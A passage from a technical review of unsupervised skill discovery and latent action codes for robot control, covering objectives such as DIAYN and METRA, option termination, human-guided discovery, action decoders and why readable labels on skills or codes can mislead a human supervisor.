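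In the other version, skill 1 puts a cup on a shelf and returns the arm to rest, succeeding four times in five, while skill 2 does nothing. If the cup ends on the shelf, skill 1 must have been running. The other 60 per cent of episodes end with the cup still on the table. In those, there is a one in six chance that skill 1 was running, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the skill. So H(Z|S) is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits, which is lower than the score for the twitch, even though the cup placement is useful and no person would bother to name the twitch.

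Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, trace the problem to the mutual information objective. It reaches its maximum once the skills' states stop overlapping, so making the skills more different does not increase it further. A neural network can detect tiny numerical differences, so the overlap disappears early. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) notes that when the state has many dimensions, a discriminator can label the skills correctly from a small subset of those dimensions.

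DIAYN's randomness term should counter this, but it did not help much in a comparison in *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026). The comparison used Ant, a simulated four-legged body, and scored each method by the number of safe unit squares of floor its skills reached minus the number of unsafe ones. On a floor with hazardous areas, DIAYN's skills barely left the starting point and scored 4, while METRA, a later method, scored 1,179. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that too much randomness also makes skills harder to tell apart, because a policy that acts completely at random behaves the same way whatever z is.

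### Which behaviours the objective can find

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. In a world of three rooms, a policy might be the point (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The points that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends on the state, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward.

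The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's point and the average of all the skills. Maximising it moves the skills as far from their average as possible, which puts them at corners. Every skill that such a method finds is therefore the best possible behaviour for some reward. This gives a supervisor little reassurance, because that reward could be for something useless, such as lying on the floor.

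The method finds only a few of the corners. At the optimum, all the skills in use are equally far from the average, so each skill adds one equation. The unknowns are the position of the average and the shared distance, which together amount to one unknown per state. Once there are as many skills as states, the equations determine all the unknowns, and another skill would fit only by coincidence. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be up to about a million corners but at most 10 distinct skills. In one of the three-state examples, the optimum has only two skills.

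Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the average of the skills is the best worst-case starting point for learning an unknown task, if the agent can adapt by an idealised method that moves directly between distributions of states. They call this model of learning somewhat unrealistic. Their analysis gives every skill its own parameters, while real systems share one network across skills. A robot's continuous states also do not yield a useful count.

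Even so, a list of discovered skills can leave out things the agent is able to do. In the 2018 experiments, HalfCheetah could copy an expert that stood upright, flipped or fell on its face by running whichever skill matched best. None of its skills could copy a handstand, though further training could still teach it to do one.

### Rewarding distance

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replace mutual information with a measure that keeps growing as the skills move apart. It is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another, and it depends on how far apart states are. METRA defines that as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. In practice it trains a network φ that places each state in a small map, and the policy receives the reward

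r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

with the constraint that states one step apart are never more than 1 apart on the map. The variable z is a direction, and the agent earns reward by moving that way. Over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel and only the movement from the first state to the last one counts.

In the earlier example, the useful action, moving the cup, now scores higher than turning the wrist. A wrist turn that takes one step can move the state by at most 1 on the map, so it can earn at most 1 if z has length 1. If moving the cup takes 60 steps, and bringing it back takes at least as many, that skill can earn up to 60, or 48 on average if it succeeds four times in five.

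Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods on five simulated bodies and scenes, with eight random seeds. It was the only method that learned to move a four-legged body and a humanoid around from camera images. Other work changes the definition of distance. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce, so that training moves on from easy motions to harder ones. Distance-based and mutual-information methods may differ less than their formulas suggest. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) summarises an analysis by Zheng and colleagues that treats METRA as a form of mutual-information learning.

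A skill can cover a long distance without being a meaningful behaviour. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that a four-legged agent trained with METRA mostly moved by rolling. METRA also limits the distance between two states to the length of the shorter journey between them, in either direction. Its designers acknowledge that this limit may be too strict when the journeys there and back differ in length. For example, a robot can break a glass in one step but can never mend it, so METRA's map would place the broken glass right next to the whole one.

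*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) measures meaning more directly. A vision-language model describes a video of each skill, and the score is the average difference between the descriptions. Skills learned with guidance from games scored about twice as high as those from the strongest unguided method on Ant and on G1, a humanoid robot, and 28 per cent higher on a Franka robot arm. The score does not test whether a person would predict the right movement from a description.

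### Options that shrink to one step or take over the task

The methods above fix how long a skill lasts. An agent that learns its stop rules from a task reward can get them wrong, so that each option lasts only a single step or one option runs for the whole episode. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, repeats an explanation from the paper on option-critic, a widely used method for learning options: single commands are enough to solve any task, so the reward gives the agent no reason to keep long options.

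The usual remedy for options that end too soon is a deliberation cost c, a small penalty for switching. Write A for the value of continuing the current option minus the average value of choosing again. Training normally makes an option more likely to stop wherever A is below 0, but with the cost it does so only where A is below −c. If choosing again is worth 0.02 more than continuing, training still favors stopping with a cost of 0.01 but not with a cost of 0.05. In *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), options trained with the cost lasted longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had a decision to make and a supervisor could usefully check it.

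Someone has to choose the cost c for each environment, and setting it too high can make the agent keep using a poor option. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) instead learns a separate cost for each state and option. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another overview, describes a method for the opposite failure that learns start rules, which make an option available only in some states. *Discovering Temporal Structure* still lists a general solution as an open problem.

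Either failure makes the labels useless for oversight. A one-step option covers no more behaviour than a single command, and an option that runs for the whole task can only be accurately labelled "does the task". DIAYN avoids the second problem by drawing its skills at random during training. An earlier method learned how often to use each skill, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon used only a handful, because only its most frequently used skills improved.

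### Skills that change with the random seed

Two training runs can find different sets of skills that are equally good. For a square grid and two skills, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that having one skill cover the top half and the other the bottom half is an optimum of DIAYN's objective without the randomness term. Splitting the grid into left and right halves does equally well. A supervisor who learned from one run that skill 1 stays in the top half could find that it stays in the left half in the next run.

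The same paper reports that changing the seed makes no noticeable difference to the skills. The plots it cites for this show how many skills the agent uses, how much reward they earn and how varied that reward is. All three can stay the same while skill 1 changes from a run to a flip, so they are not evidence that a label keeps its meaning.

Applying the same rotation to METRA's map φ and to every direction z changes neither the reward nor the constraint. It also leaves the distribution of z unchanged, because z is equally likely to point in any direction. The direction that corresponds to north in one run can therefore correspond to east in another. As with codes learned from video, a list of names for the directions applies only to the trained model it was made for.

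### Steering discovery with words, videos and labels

The simplest way to make skills readable is to limit what the discriminator can use to tell them apart. When Eysenbach and colleagues let DIAYN's discriminator see only Ant's centre of mass, it could distinguish skills only by where the body went, and a controller that used those skills did better at navigation.

Rho and colleagues use language for the same purpose. A fixed rule translates each simulated state into a sentence, a language model describes the state according to a user's prompt, and another network turns the description into a vector. The method replaces METRA's count of steps between two states with 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. In one task, the model is prompted to describe the distance between the robot's hand and an object and, once the object has moved, how far it has moved. Waving the arm doesn't change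 the description, so it earns no reward. In another, four skills from one training run handled only the edible objects among the four on the table. A user can also type a description of the state they want, and a further network picks the skill.

The prompt determines which differences earn reward, but it does not forbid anything. If it doesn't mention a vase, breaking the vase doesn't change the description, so the agent's reward stays the same. The method also needs a rule that turns states into sentences, which is easy to write in a simulator but much harder on a real robot.

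Several other methods multiply METRA's reward by a weight w that is high for behaviour people want and low for behaviour they don't:

r = w · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

In *Do's and Don'ts*, the weight comes from a classifier trained on eight videos, usually four of desired and four of undesired behaviour. The videos need no action labels. With running as the desired behaviour and random movement as the undesired one, the four-legged body learned to run upright instead of rolling. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) gets its weight from a large pretrained model, and acknowledges that the model's scores are not guaranteed to be suitable. The model also scores one state at a time, so it may miss a process that goes wrong between acceptable states.

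Luan and colleagues get theirs from 40 short clips that a teacher labels good, neutral or bad. For a new state, the method measures the distance on the map to the nearest example of each kind. If the state is 0.5 from a bad example and 3 from the nearest good and neutral ones, its weight is 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 2. This table gives their scores for Ant, with safe squares minus unsafe ones, averaged over five seeds:

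| Method | Go north | Stay in range | Avoid holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| METRA | −1,426 | −1,247 | 1,179 |
| *Do's and Don'ts*, adapted to learn from the agent's own data | 1,307 | −428 | 1,132 |
| COLLIE, 40 labels | 1,333 | 362 | 1,149 |
| Hand-written weight | 1,381 | 621 | 1,296 |

Forty labels help a lot in the first two columns. In the last, METRA does slightly better without guidance, probably because the holes take up little of the floor and falling into one subtracts only one square from the score. A score of 362 could mean 362 safe squares and no unsafe ones, or 500 safe and 138 unsafe. In a separate test that penalised hazardous areas, COLLIE's average skill scored −913 on the range task and its best skill 674, so many of its skills probably still left the range. The labels came from a program that applied fixed rules. With only 10 labels, the score for going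 north fell to 801 and varied widely between seeds.

Multiplying the reward by a weight also weakens the guidance in a way the scores do not show. A low weight removes most of the reward for entering a bad area but adds no penalty. Suppose a trench five steps wide separates the agent from 40 steps of safe floor, with a weight of 0.1 in the trench and 1 elsewhere. Crossing earns up to 40.5 and stopping at the edge earns nothing more, so an agent that can survive the trench will learn to cross it.

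### Naming skills while the agent learns them

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask people to name behaviours instead of rating them. A person watches a short clip and assigns it to a category, such as "running", or marks it irrelevant. A network is trained to predict the category, and part of the skill variable specifies which category the agent should perform. With four categories, the entries 0, 1, 0, 0 might stand for a backflip, and the agent gets more reward when the network classifies its behaviour as one. Every skill therefore has an intended name, but the test of whether the behaviour fits is a trained network's prediction, so the name needs the same kind of checking as the name of a latent action code.

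Asking people which of two clips they prefer becomes less efficient as the number of skill categories grows. Hussonnois and colleagues prove that the chance of a comparison being informative about a wanted category falls in proportion to the number of categories, while the chance of a label being informative does not. In a two-dimensional navigation task with 2 to 16 categories, skills trained on preferences began to miss categories when there were four, while skills trained on labels covered the categories far more evenly.

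Most of the experiments used 1,400 simulated labels on each body. In the one test with people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, or three seconds each. They could work that fast because each clip was a single picture of a path across a flat room. Clips of a robot arm would take longer to label, and people who had not designed the task might disagree about the names.

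In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), the same group's method based on preferences, a single number sets how strongly the preferences count. When it is negative, the agent discovers skills contrary to human values, so the paper recommends keeping it positive. Anyone who can edit the training settings can reverse the guidance, so a supervisor should check the finished skills as well as the feedback.

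### Unsafe behaviour during discovery

This kind of feedback arrives after the agent has acted. Luan and colleagues' teacher labels clips of past behavior, and their weight starts at 1 everywhere and changes gradually, so the earliest exploration has no guidance. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine the first bad fall may do expensive damage before the teacher can label it.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes URSA, which discovers skills on real robots and treats safety as a constraint instead of a weighted term in the reward. A second network, the safety critic, estimates C(s, z), the total future cost of running skill z from state s, where cost stands for events such as falls. Training maximises the value of each skill subject to C(s, z) ≤ 0, so a high reward can't compensate for breaking the constraint. But the critic learns from experience, so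 its estimates are likely to be worst in states the robot has rarely visited, which are the states that discovery sends it to. An earlier method by Kim and colleagues (2023) also used constraints, but a person had to write them as formulas beforehand.

### How skills compare with codes from video

Learning skills through interaction avoids some of the problems of learning latent actions from video. A skill's policy outputs real commands, so no decoder can turn a correct label into the wrong motion. Exogenous change also matters less. A curtain blowing in the background moves the same way whichever skill the agent has drawn, so it doesn't help the discriminator infer z and adds nothing to I(S;Z). The loss for a latent action model, by contrast, falls when the code records the curtain's motion.

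The drawback is that each body has to gather its own experience, including falls, and cannot draw on the large supply of human video. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, take an intermediate approach. They divide unlabelled recordings of two games, Craftax and Minecraft, into segments and use a grammar to group short segments into longer ones. This gives a hierarchy of long behaviours without action labels or rewards, but a segment of a recording is not yet a policy that an agent can run. Their test of using the hierarchies to train agents was only a proof of concept.

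An agent usually has fewer skills to label than latent action codes. METRA used 24 skills in a simulated kitchen, so an auditor making 300 checks per label would need 7,200 checks, compared with 38,400 for a codebook of 128 codes. But each check of a skill covers a whole behaviour. DIAYN's controller kept each skill for 100 steps when Ant had to navigate. If each step had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, about 9.5 per cent of 100-step runs would cause harm. A supervisor who approves one label approves all 100 steps, and the label may correctly describe where the robot ends up but omit what it hits on the way.

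## Turning codes into real controls with few labelled examples

A code learned from video can't control a robot until an action decoder translates it into real commands, whereas a skill that an agent discovers by acting already produces them. The decoder is usually the smallest network in the chain and learns from the fewest examples. If it mistranslates a code, the robot makes the wrong movement even if the policy chose the right code.

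### Fitting the decoder

Training adjusts the decoder d to minimise the average squared error between the recorded command a and the command that d computes from the inferred code z:

‖a − d(z)‖²

In a game with a few buttons, the decoder instead outputs a probability for each button, and training raises the probability of the recorded one. Schmidt and Jiang use a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. A network this small is enough because the codes already fall into groups that resemble the real actions, so the decoder mostly has to learn which group goes with which button.

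With about 200 labelled transitions, Schmidt and Jiang's agent matched one that had learned from scratch by trial and error over 4 million steps, but that agent had reached only 44 per cent of the expert's score. More labels improved performance until it levelled off below what the same latent policy achieved when it could practise in the game. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because a code can stand for different actions in different states, and their decoder receives only the code.

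The obvious remedy is to give the decoder the current frame o as well, so that it computes d(z, o). Suppose that, as in Lachapelle's example, a code means "left" (−1) in one room and "right" (+1) in another, and that the labelled data contain both equally often. A decoder trained to minimize squared error on the code alone outputs the average, 0, so the robot stands still in both rooms. If it also receives the frame, it can output −1 in the first room and +1 in the second. In general, the smallest mean squared error a code-only decoder can reach is the average variance of the command among transitions that share a code. Adding the frame lowers this minimum or leaves it unchanged, because the variance is then taken among transitions that share both the code and the frame.

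With the second input, however, the decoder needs more labels, as Lachapelle expected, since 200 labels spread over ten rooms leave 20 per room. The decoder can also learn to ignore the code. If the demonstrator nearly always does the same thing in the same scene, the decoder can predict the command from the frame alone, and using the code would do little to reduce the training loss. A supervisor would then be reading codes that barely affect the motors, and only the code-swapping test would reveal the problem.

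Nam and colleagues give their decoder the current observation and train it on 32 labelled runs of about 1,000 steps each. That is about 32,000 labelled transitions, or 160 times LAPO's 200. Other recent systems also differ widely in what they count as few labels. *LAFP* (Lyu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the latent policy learns in 16 video games, and *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose codes.

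| System | Labelled data | Decoder's input |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Jiang, games | About 200 transitions | Code |
| Hsu and Stone, real robot arm | 10 demonstrations per task | Code |
| Nam and colleagues, simulated bodies | 32 runs, about 32,000 transitions | Code and current frame |
| Lyu and colleagues, games | 10 per cent of about 2.6 million frames per game | Code |
| Ki and colleagues, simulated tasks | 5 or 1 per cent of transitions | Code |

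More labels do not make up for a poor set of codes. Nam and colleagues varied the number of labelled runs from 16 to 128, and used the same kind of decoder for their own codes and for LAPO's. On a task where a cheetah-like body has to run, the average return with their codes (using a codebook of 16 entries) rose from 34 to 61, while the return with LAPO's codes rose from 5 to 15. On a second running task, with a two-legged body, LAPO's codes scored 26 with 16 labelled runs and 25 with 128. A perfect run of these tasks earns about 1,000, so all of the agents performed very poorly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which codes benefit from labels than of how many labels a working robot needs.

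### Two grips that look the same

Some decoder errors remain however much labelled data a developer collects. Suppose a gripper closes on a cup with a force of 5 newtons in half of the recordings and 40 newtons in the other half, and the frames look the same. The inverse model gives both grips the same code, and the decoder has to output one force x for it. Its average squared error is

½(5 − x)² + ½(40 − x)²

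which is smallest at x = 22.5. Nobody demonstrated a grip of 22.5 newtons. It may crush a cup that needed 5 and drop one that needed 40. The error at that point is 17.5², or about 306, and it is the same with 200 labels as with 200 million.

Changing the loss does not solve the problem. With absolute error, every force between 5 and 40 newtons scores equally well, so training could settle on any of them. A decoder that outputs probabilities can at least pick 5 or 40, forces that somebody used, but it will be wrong half the time. The current frame does not help either if the cups look alike. The missing information has to come from another sensor, such as a force sensor in the fingers, or from an instruction identifying the full cup.

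To test how often different commands share an outcome, Ki and colleagues sampled outcomes for a simulated arm that moves a cube, then searched for substantially different short command sequences that reached each outcome within a fixed tolerance. They found at least two for 95 per cent of the outcomes. Much of this ambiguity is probably harmless, since an arm can reach the same spot by several routes. It becomes harmful when the average of two good commands is a bad one. If half of the demonstrators steer left around a vase and half steer right, and the code records only the arrival on the far side, a decoder trained with squared error averages the two and steers into the vase.

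Delayed effects cause a related error. Schmidt and Jiang warn that a latent policy reproduces the visible effects of an action, so if the effect comes late, the code does too. For example, if a button opens a door half a second after someone presses it, then at ten steps a second the door moves five steps after the press, when the recorded command is "do nothing". A decoder trained on codes and commands paired from the same step learns to translate the code for an opening door into "do nothing". Longer windows of frames can reduce this problem, because the inverse model can then connect the press with the door.

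### Codes that never appear in the labelled data

Other errors do shrink with more data, but slowly for the codes that are used least. If a code occurs once in 1,000 steps and the labelled steps are independent, the chance that 200 of them contain no example of it is

(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The decoder was therefore probably never trained on that code. The developer needs about 3,000 labelled steps for a 95 per cent chance of at least one example, and one example is very little to learn from. In use, a robot that chooses two codes a second would choose this one about seven times an hour.

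Labelled steps usually come in runs, so they cover rare codes less well than the same number of independent steps would. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps, and a code appears 50 times in one run out of every 50 and never in the others, an average of once in 1,000 steps. A set of 32 runs then has a probability of 0.98³², or about 0.52, of missing the code entirely. A code for letting go because someone's hand is in the way is likely to be concentrated in a few runs like this.

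The decoder's output for a code with no labelled examples depends on how the codes are arranged. If similar motions have nearby codes, the decoder will probably output something close to the commands it learned for the neighbours, which may be good enough. If the nearest labelled code stands for a different motion, the robot will make that motion or a blend of motions. The training loss doesn't reflect this error because it averages only over labelled examples.

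A developer can easily find the gaps in the labelled set by using the inverse model to assign codes to the whole video collection, then counting to see which common codes have no labelled examples. Filling the gaps is harder, because somebody has to make the robot perform those motions, and the developer may not yet know what they are. The labels also have to come from the robot body that will act, since using a different arm or hand introduces further errors.

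### Codes inferred from two frames and codes predicted from one

The decoder learns from inferred codes but receives predicted ones when the robot acts, so it can do well on every labelled example and still control the robot badly.

Lyu and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a decoder on the inverse model's codes, then trained a latent policy by ordinary behaviour cloning. They translated the policy's output either with the first decoder, unchanged, or with a new one trained after the policy was finished. Across the 16 games, the agent reached the maximum score in 53.9 per cent of episodes with the new decoder and 44.6 per cent with the reused one. In the game Miner, success fell from 31.8 per cent with the new decoder to 0.2 per cent with the reused one.

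The gap of 9.3 points measures only the damage that a new decoder can repair. Behaviour cloning with squared error also averages over the different things an expert might do next, as the first section described, and no decoder can recover a choice that the policy has already averaged away. To avoid averaging, Lyu and colleagues use flow matching, a method that produces samples instead of a single best guess. In training, it mixes the inferred code z with a random vector z₀:

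z_τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The policy receives the mixture, τ and the current frame, and learns to output z. At run time it starts from pure noise and moves towards its own prediction in three steps. Different random starts can end at different codes, so in a spot where experts go left half the time, the policy should produce the code for "left" about half the time and rarely anything in between.

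The flow policy succeeded in 62.6 per cent of episodes on average, and in 87.0 per cent in Miner. Reusing the first decoder gave the same average, which suggests that the predicted codes closely resembled the inferred ones. Behaviour cloning did slightly better than the flow policy in StarPilot and FruitBot. The games have discrete buttons and Lyu and colleagues trained a separate model for each game, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a robot arm.

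Sampling can pair the wrong code with an action when training the decoder. If the recorded expert went right but the policy samples the code for "left", a decoder trained on that pair learns that "left" means right. Lyu and colleagues reduce this problem by starting the sampling from a point between the noise and the inferred code, which keeps the sample near what the expert did. This raised average success by only 1.3 points compared with starting from noise. It added 9.4 points in the game CaveFlyer, but reusing the first decoder without further training did even better there (33.0 per cent against 27.8).

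Adjusting the latent policy together with the new decoder, instead of keeping it fixed, lowered the flow policy's success from 62.6 to 50.6 per cent and left it at zero in two games, while the behaviour-cloned policy hardly changed. A supervisor with a dictionary of codes would also want the policy frozen, so in this case the safer choice did not reduce performance.

Sometimes the frame also doesn't show a policy which of two codes is right. Wang (2026), in *LatentVLA*, gives the example of a gripper near an object, which looks much the same whether it is approaching or moving away. If half of the training frames come from each phase, a policy that averages the two will output roughly no movement, and one that samples may turn back halfway. Giving the decoder the frame doesn't help, because the frame is the same in both cases. The policy needs other information, such as earlier frames or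 a record of task progress. Wang adds an explicit representation of time and attention guided by the instruction, and plans in a continuous code space. This system outperformed earlier ones on real two-armed tasks, but the comparison tests all of these changes together. Nam and colleagues take a simpler approach and give their policies a stack of three frames, which shows which way the gripper has been moving.

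On 20 robot demonstrations kept out of training, Hsu and Stone compared the true commands with commands decoded from two sets of codes, those inferred from the demonstrations and those predicted by a policy. They call codes decodable if the error is low for inferred codes, and modelable if it is low for predicted ones. A version of their system without the loss term that aligns the codes and the policy with a fixed vision model had low error on inferred codes but did less well on predicted ones. It succeeded 45 per cent of the time on a subset of the real tasks, against 83 per cent for the full system. An auditor who tested the decoder only on codes inferred from recorded video would have approved the weaker version.

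Training the parts together also helped when labels were scarce. Unlike the original recipe, Hsu and Stone's method uses the labels to shape the codes as well as to fit the decoder. On ten long simulated tasks, each with 50 demonstrations of which only five had action labels, adding their method raised the success rate of one standard policy from 31 to 54 per cent and of another from 19 to 59 per cent. On a real arm, with 10 labelled robot demonstrations and 40 human videos per task, their method succeeded 70 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for a policy trained on the robot demonstrations alone. The exception was opening an oven, where their method succeeded in 6 trials out of 20 and the robot-only policy in 7.

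Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LARA*, also train the codes and the robot policy together. They align the code with the internal features of a network that generates motor commands, and report average gains of roughly 5 to 15 per cent, depending on how they apply the method. That network doesn't take the code as an input, which removes the mismatch between inferred and predicted codes but also means a supervisor has no code to read.

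### Predicting the robot's own state

Many datasets of robot video also record joint positions and commands, but most methods for learning codes don't use them. *villa-X* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses them while the codes are being learned. Alongside the usual forward model, which predicts the next frame, it trains a small second network that takes the robot's current state and the code, and predicts the robot's state and commands a few steps later. Human video has no such records, so for that video *villa-X* skips the second network and uses only the frame-prediction loss. The second network also receives a label for the dataset and its control frequency, so that the code doesn't have to carry details of one particular robot.

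Because the prediction is in real units, a supervisor could read where the joints should be a moment later without first building a dictionary of codes. Chen and colleagues also used the network as a decoder, turning codes from video into commands and running them in a simulator. In the examples they show, the motion closely followed the original.

They tested the codes by freezing them and training a small network to predict the command from the code, using robot data that neither version had been trained on. They judged each prediction by its worst dimension instead of the average. This is a sensible choice for safety, because a prediction that gets the arm's position and rotation right but the gripper wrong can have a low average error and still make the robot drop the cup. The version with state prediction had a small worst error in more of the test cases and a large one in fewer.

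They measured how much this helped a policy in simulation, using four tasks on each of two robots. The figures are each robot's average success rate after training on a reduced mixture of robot data and human clips.

| Version | Google robot | WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 44.9% | 40.8% |
| Codes learned without state prediction | 43.8% | 32.3% |
| No codes | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| Codes used only in pretraining, as in LAPA | 34.2% | 1.0% |
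| Codes from a separate planner, as in GO-1 | 25.7% | 14.8% |

State prediction added an average of 8.5 points on the WidowX and only 1.1 on the Google robot. Without it, codes helped a great deal on the Google robot and not at all on the WidowX. On the Google robot's drawer task, the version without state prediction did better (42.6 against 38.4 per cent), while on the WidowX's cube-stacking task the full system succeeded about three times as often. The last two rows also show that how a policy uses its codes can matter more than how the codes were learned. Chen and colleagues criticise GO-1 for teacher forcing, which means training one part of a system on correct inputs that another part will have to predict at run time. Lyu and colleagues measured the same mismatch between training and run-time inputs.

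On a real arm with a gripper, the full villa-X system beat a version without codes on three of five tasks and had one fewer success in ten trials on each of the other two. But in a later comparison, Hsu and Stone trained a new policy and decoder on top of villa-X's released inverse model and got 27 per cent success on their real tasks, against 70 per cent for their own method. They didn't use villa-X's own policy, so the result reflects only the codes, with very few demonstrations.

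State prediction does not solve the problem of the two grips. The inverse model still infers the code from frames, so if the frames don't distinguish 5 newtons from 40, the code can't either, whatever the second network has to predict. villa-X's policy, like Moto's, can also act without its codes, so a supervisor can't assume that the command followed from the code on the screen. Chen and colleagues cut every connection from the codes to the part that produces commands in half of the training cases, and hid half of the codes in the rest.

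### Choosing codes by their estimated value

A policy trained by imitation mostly chooses codes that demonstrators used in similar scenes. Reinforcement learning instead searches for the code that leads to the most reward. This makes errors in the chain matter more, because the search can select codes that those errors make look rewarding.

When the agent learns from recorded data, a network estimates the value of each code in each state, and the policy moves towards codes with high estimates. Each estimate has some error, and the code with the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error. If eight codes are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.4 on average. With 128 codes, it is too high by about 2.6.

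Suppose that in some scene the ordinary codes all have an estimated value of at most 1.0, and a rare code has an estimated value of 1.2 but a true value of 0.2. An imitating policy picks the rare code as often as the demonstrators did, say once in 1,000 steps, while a policy that maximises estimated value picks it every time. A set of 200 labelled steps would miss this code with probability 0.82. Rare codes have the least data for both value estimation and decoding, so a policy that maximises estimated value tends to pick the codes that the decoder handles least reliably.

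Ki and colleagues study a version of this problem. They call a code realisable in a state if some physical action there leads to the outcome the code stands for. To measure how far a code z is from being realisable in state s, they use

δ(s, z) = inf ‖I(s, s′) − z‖

where I is the inverse model and s′ ranges over every state the machine can reach in one step from s. The result is zero if an available action produces exactly that code. In their simulated cube task, codes had almost no error in the states they came from. When the researchers applied the same codes in other states, 73 per cent exceeded their threshold. "Lift the cube" makes sense with the cube in the gripper and is impossible with the cube a metre away, and a value network that generalises poorly may recommend it anyway. They also found points between two realisable codes that were not realisable themselves, so a policy that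 averages can produce an impossible code out of two possible ones.

The 73 per cent figure measures how many wrong choices are available to an optimiser in one simulated task, not how often a policy trained with reinforcement learning makes them. The researchers moved the codes between states themselves, and their search for a suitable action was finite, so it may have missed some. The figure also concerns whether an outcome is possible at all, not whether the decoder correctly translates a possible one.

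Their theorem gives conditions under which a better policy over codes is also a better policy on the real machine. The policy may use only combinations of state and code that occur in the recorded data, each combination must lead to a single next state, and chance must play no part. The decoder must output a command that was recorded in that state and produced that next state. The machine then passes through exactly the states that the value calculation assumed and earns exactly the calculated return. The theorem assumes a perfect decoder that receives the state, but the decoder in their system receives only the code and learns from 5 or 1 per cent of the transitions, so the guarantee does not cover the decoder errors described above.

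In line with the theorem, their method, LAPIS, learns from recorded combinations of state and code, and it uses a flow policy to avoid averaging. On all five of their visual manipulation tasks, with labels for 5 per cent of the data, it had the highest success rate among methods that choose codes. This is indirect evidence that straying from the data hurts performance, though LAPIS also differs from the other methods in other ways.

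Rewards that depend on force raise a separate problem. Suppose a developer subtracts a point whenever the grip exceeds 10 newtons. The 5-newton and 40-newton grips share a code, so the policy has one grip option with an average penalty of half a point. It can grip or not, but it can't choose the gentle grip. Ki and colleagues prove that the best policy over codes is also the best physical policy, but their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the states before and after the action. Many safety rules depend on the command itself, so the proof doesn't cover them.

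When an agent practises on the real task, it is rewarded for what the decoded motion actually did. Schmidt and Jiang's agents learned this way from a mixture of labelled steps and rewards, matched the expert on average and beat it in 9 of 16 games. Practice corrects decoding errors that lower the reward, but it reinforces those that raise it. Suppose the code for "push the block gently" decodes to a hard shove that gets the block to its target sooner. The agent will learn to choose that code more often, so the robot will appear gentler in a log of its codes even though it is shoving the block more often.

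### A correct plan and a wrong motion

Suppose a supervisor approves a robot's codes on a screen that shows a name for each code. The names were accurate when an auditor checked them against video. The robot has to move a paper cup of coffee across a table. The policy chooses the right code at every step, but the decoder has two of the faults described above.

| Name on the screen | The decoder's labelled examples | Command sent | What happens |
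|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | Plenty | Forward 10 cm | The hand arrives at the cup |
| Close the gripper | Grips of 5 N and 40 N that look alike | 22.5 N | The cup buckles |
| Lower the cup gently | None | The command for a neighbouring code, "let go" | The cup drops |

The screen shows a sensible plan from start to finish. Generating a picture of each step would not help, because the forward model receives the code, not the command, so its pictures would show an intact cup standing on the table. Chen and colleagues render villa-X's planned codes as video in this way, and suggest that a later system could reject plans that do not follow the instruction. That would catch a robot that reaches for the wrong cup, but it would miss both faults listed in the table, since they arise after the plan is complete. Changing the number format between the audit and the robot, which altered most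 of Moto's tokens, could add a third fault.

The command is in newtons and centimetres, so a supervisor who could read it would see 22.5 newtons before the fingers closed. A camera or a force sensor would reveal the mistake only as the cup gave way. But the supervisor would need to know that the cup was made of paper to recognise that this was too much force.

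## Carrying codes from human video to robots with other bodies

Decoder errors can occur even when the video shows the same robot that will act. Most of the video that makes latent codes attractive shows people, so the codes usually also have to carry over from a five-fingered hand to a two-fingered gripper. Developers hope that a single code can mean "move the cup left" whether a person or a robot moves the cup. A robot could then learn what to do from human video, and would need its own demonstrations only to learn which commands produce each movement.

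A code carries over in this way only if three conditions hold:

- The inverse model gives the same code, or a nearby one, to a hand moving the cup and to a gripper moving it, because the visible effect is the same.
- The robot has some command that produces this effect from where it is.
- The decoder has learned that command from labelled examples of this robot's body.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A person can roll a pen between finger and thumb, but a gripper with two parallel jaws can't, so a decoder that receives the right code for that movement has no correct command to output. A decoder fitted to one arm outputs joint angles that would put a longer arm's gripper in the wrong place.

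### Separate codes for hands and grippers

The usual loss does not encourage codes to have the same meaning for people and robots. Both the inverse and the forward model can distinguish a hand from a gripper in the video, so the same code can stand for one action in people and another in robots, just as it can for two different rooms.

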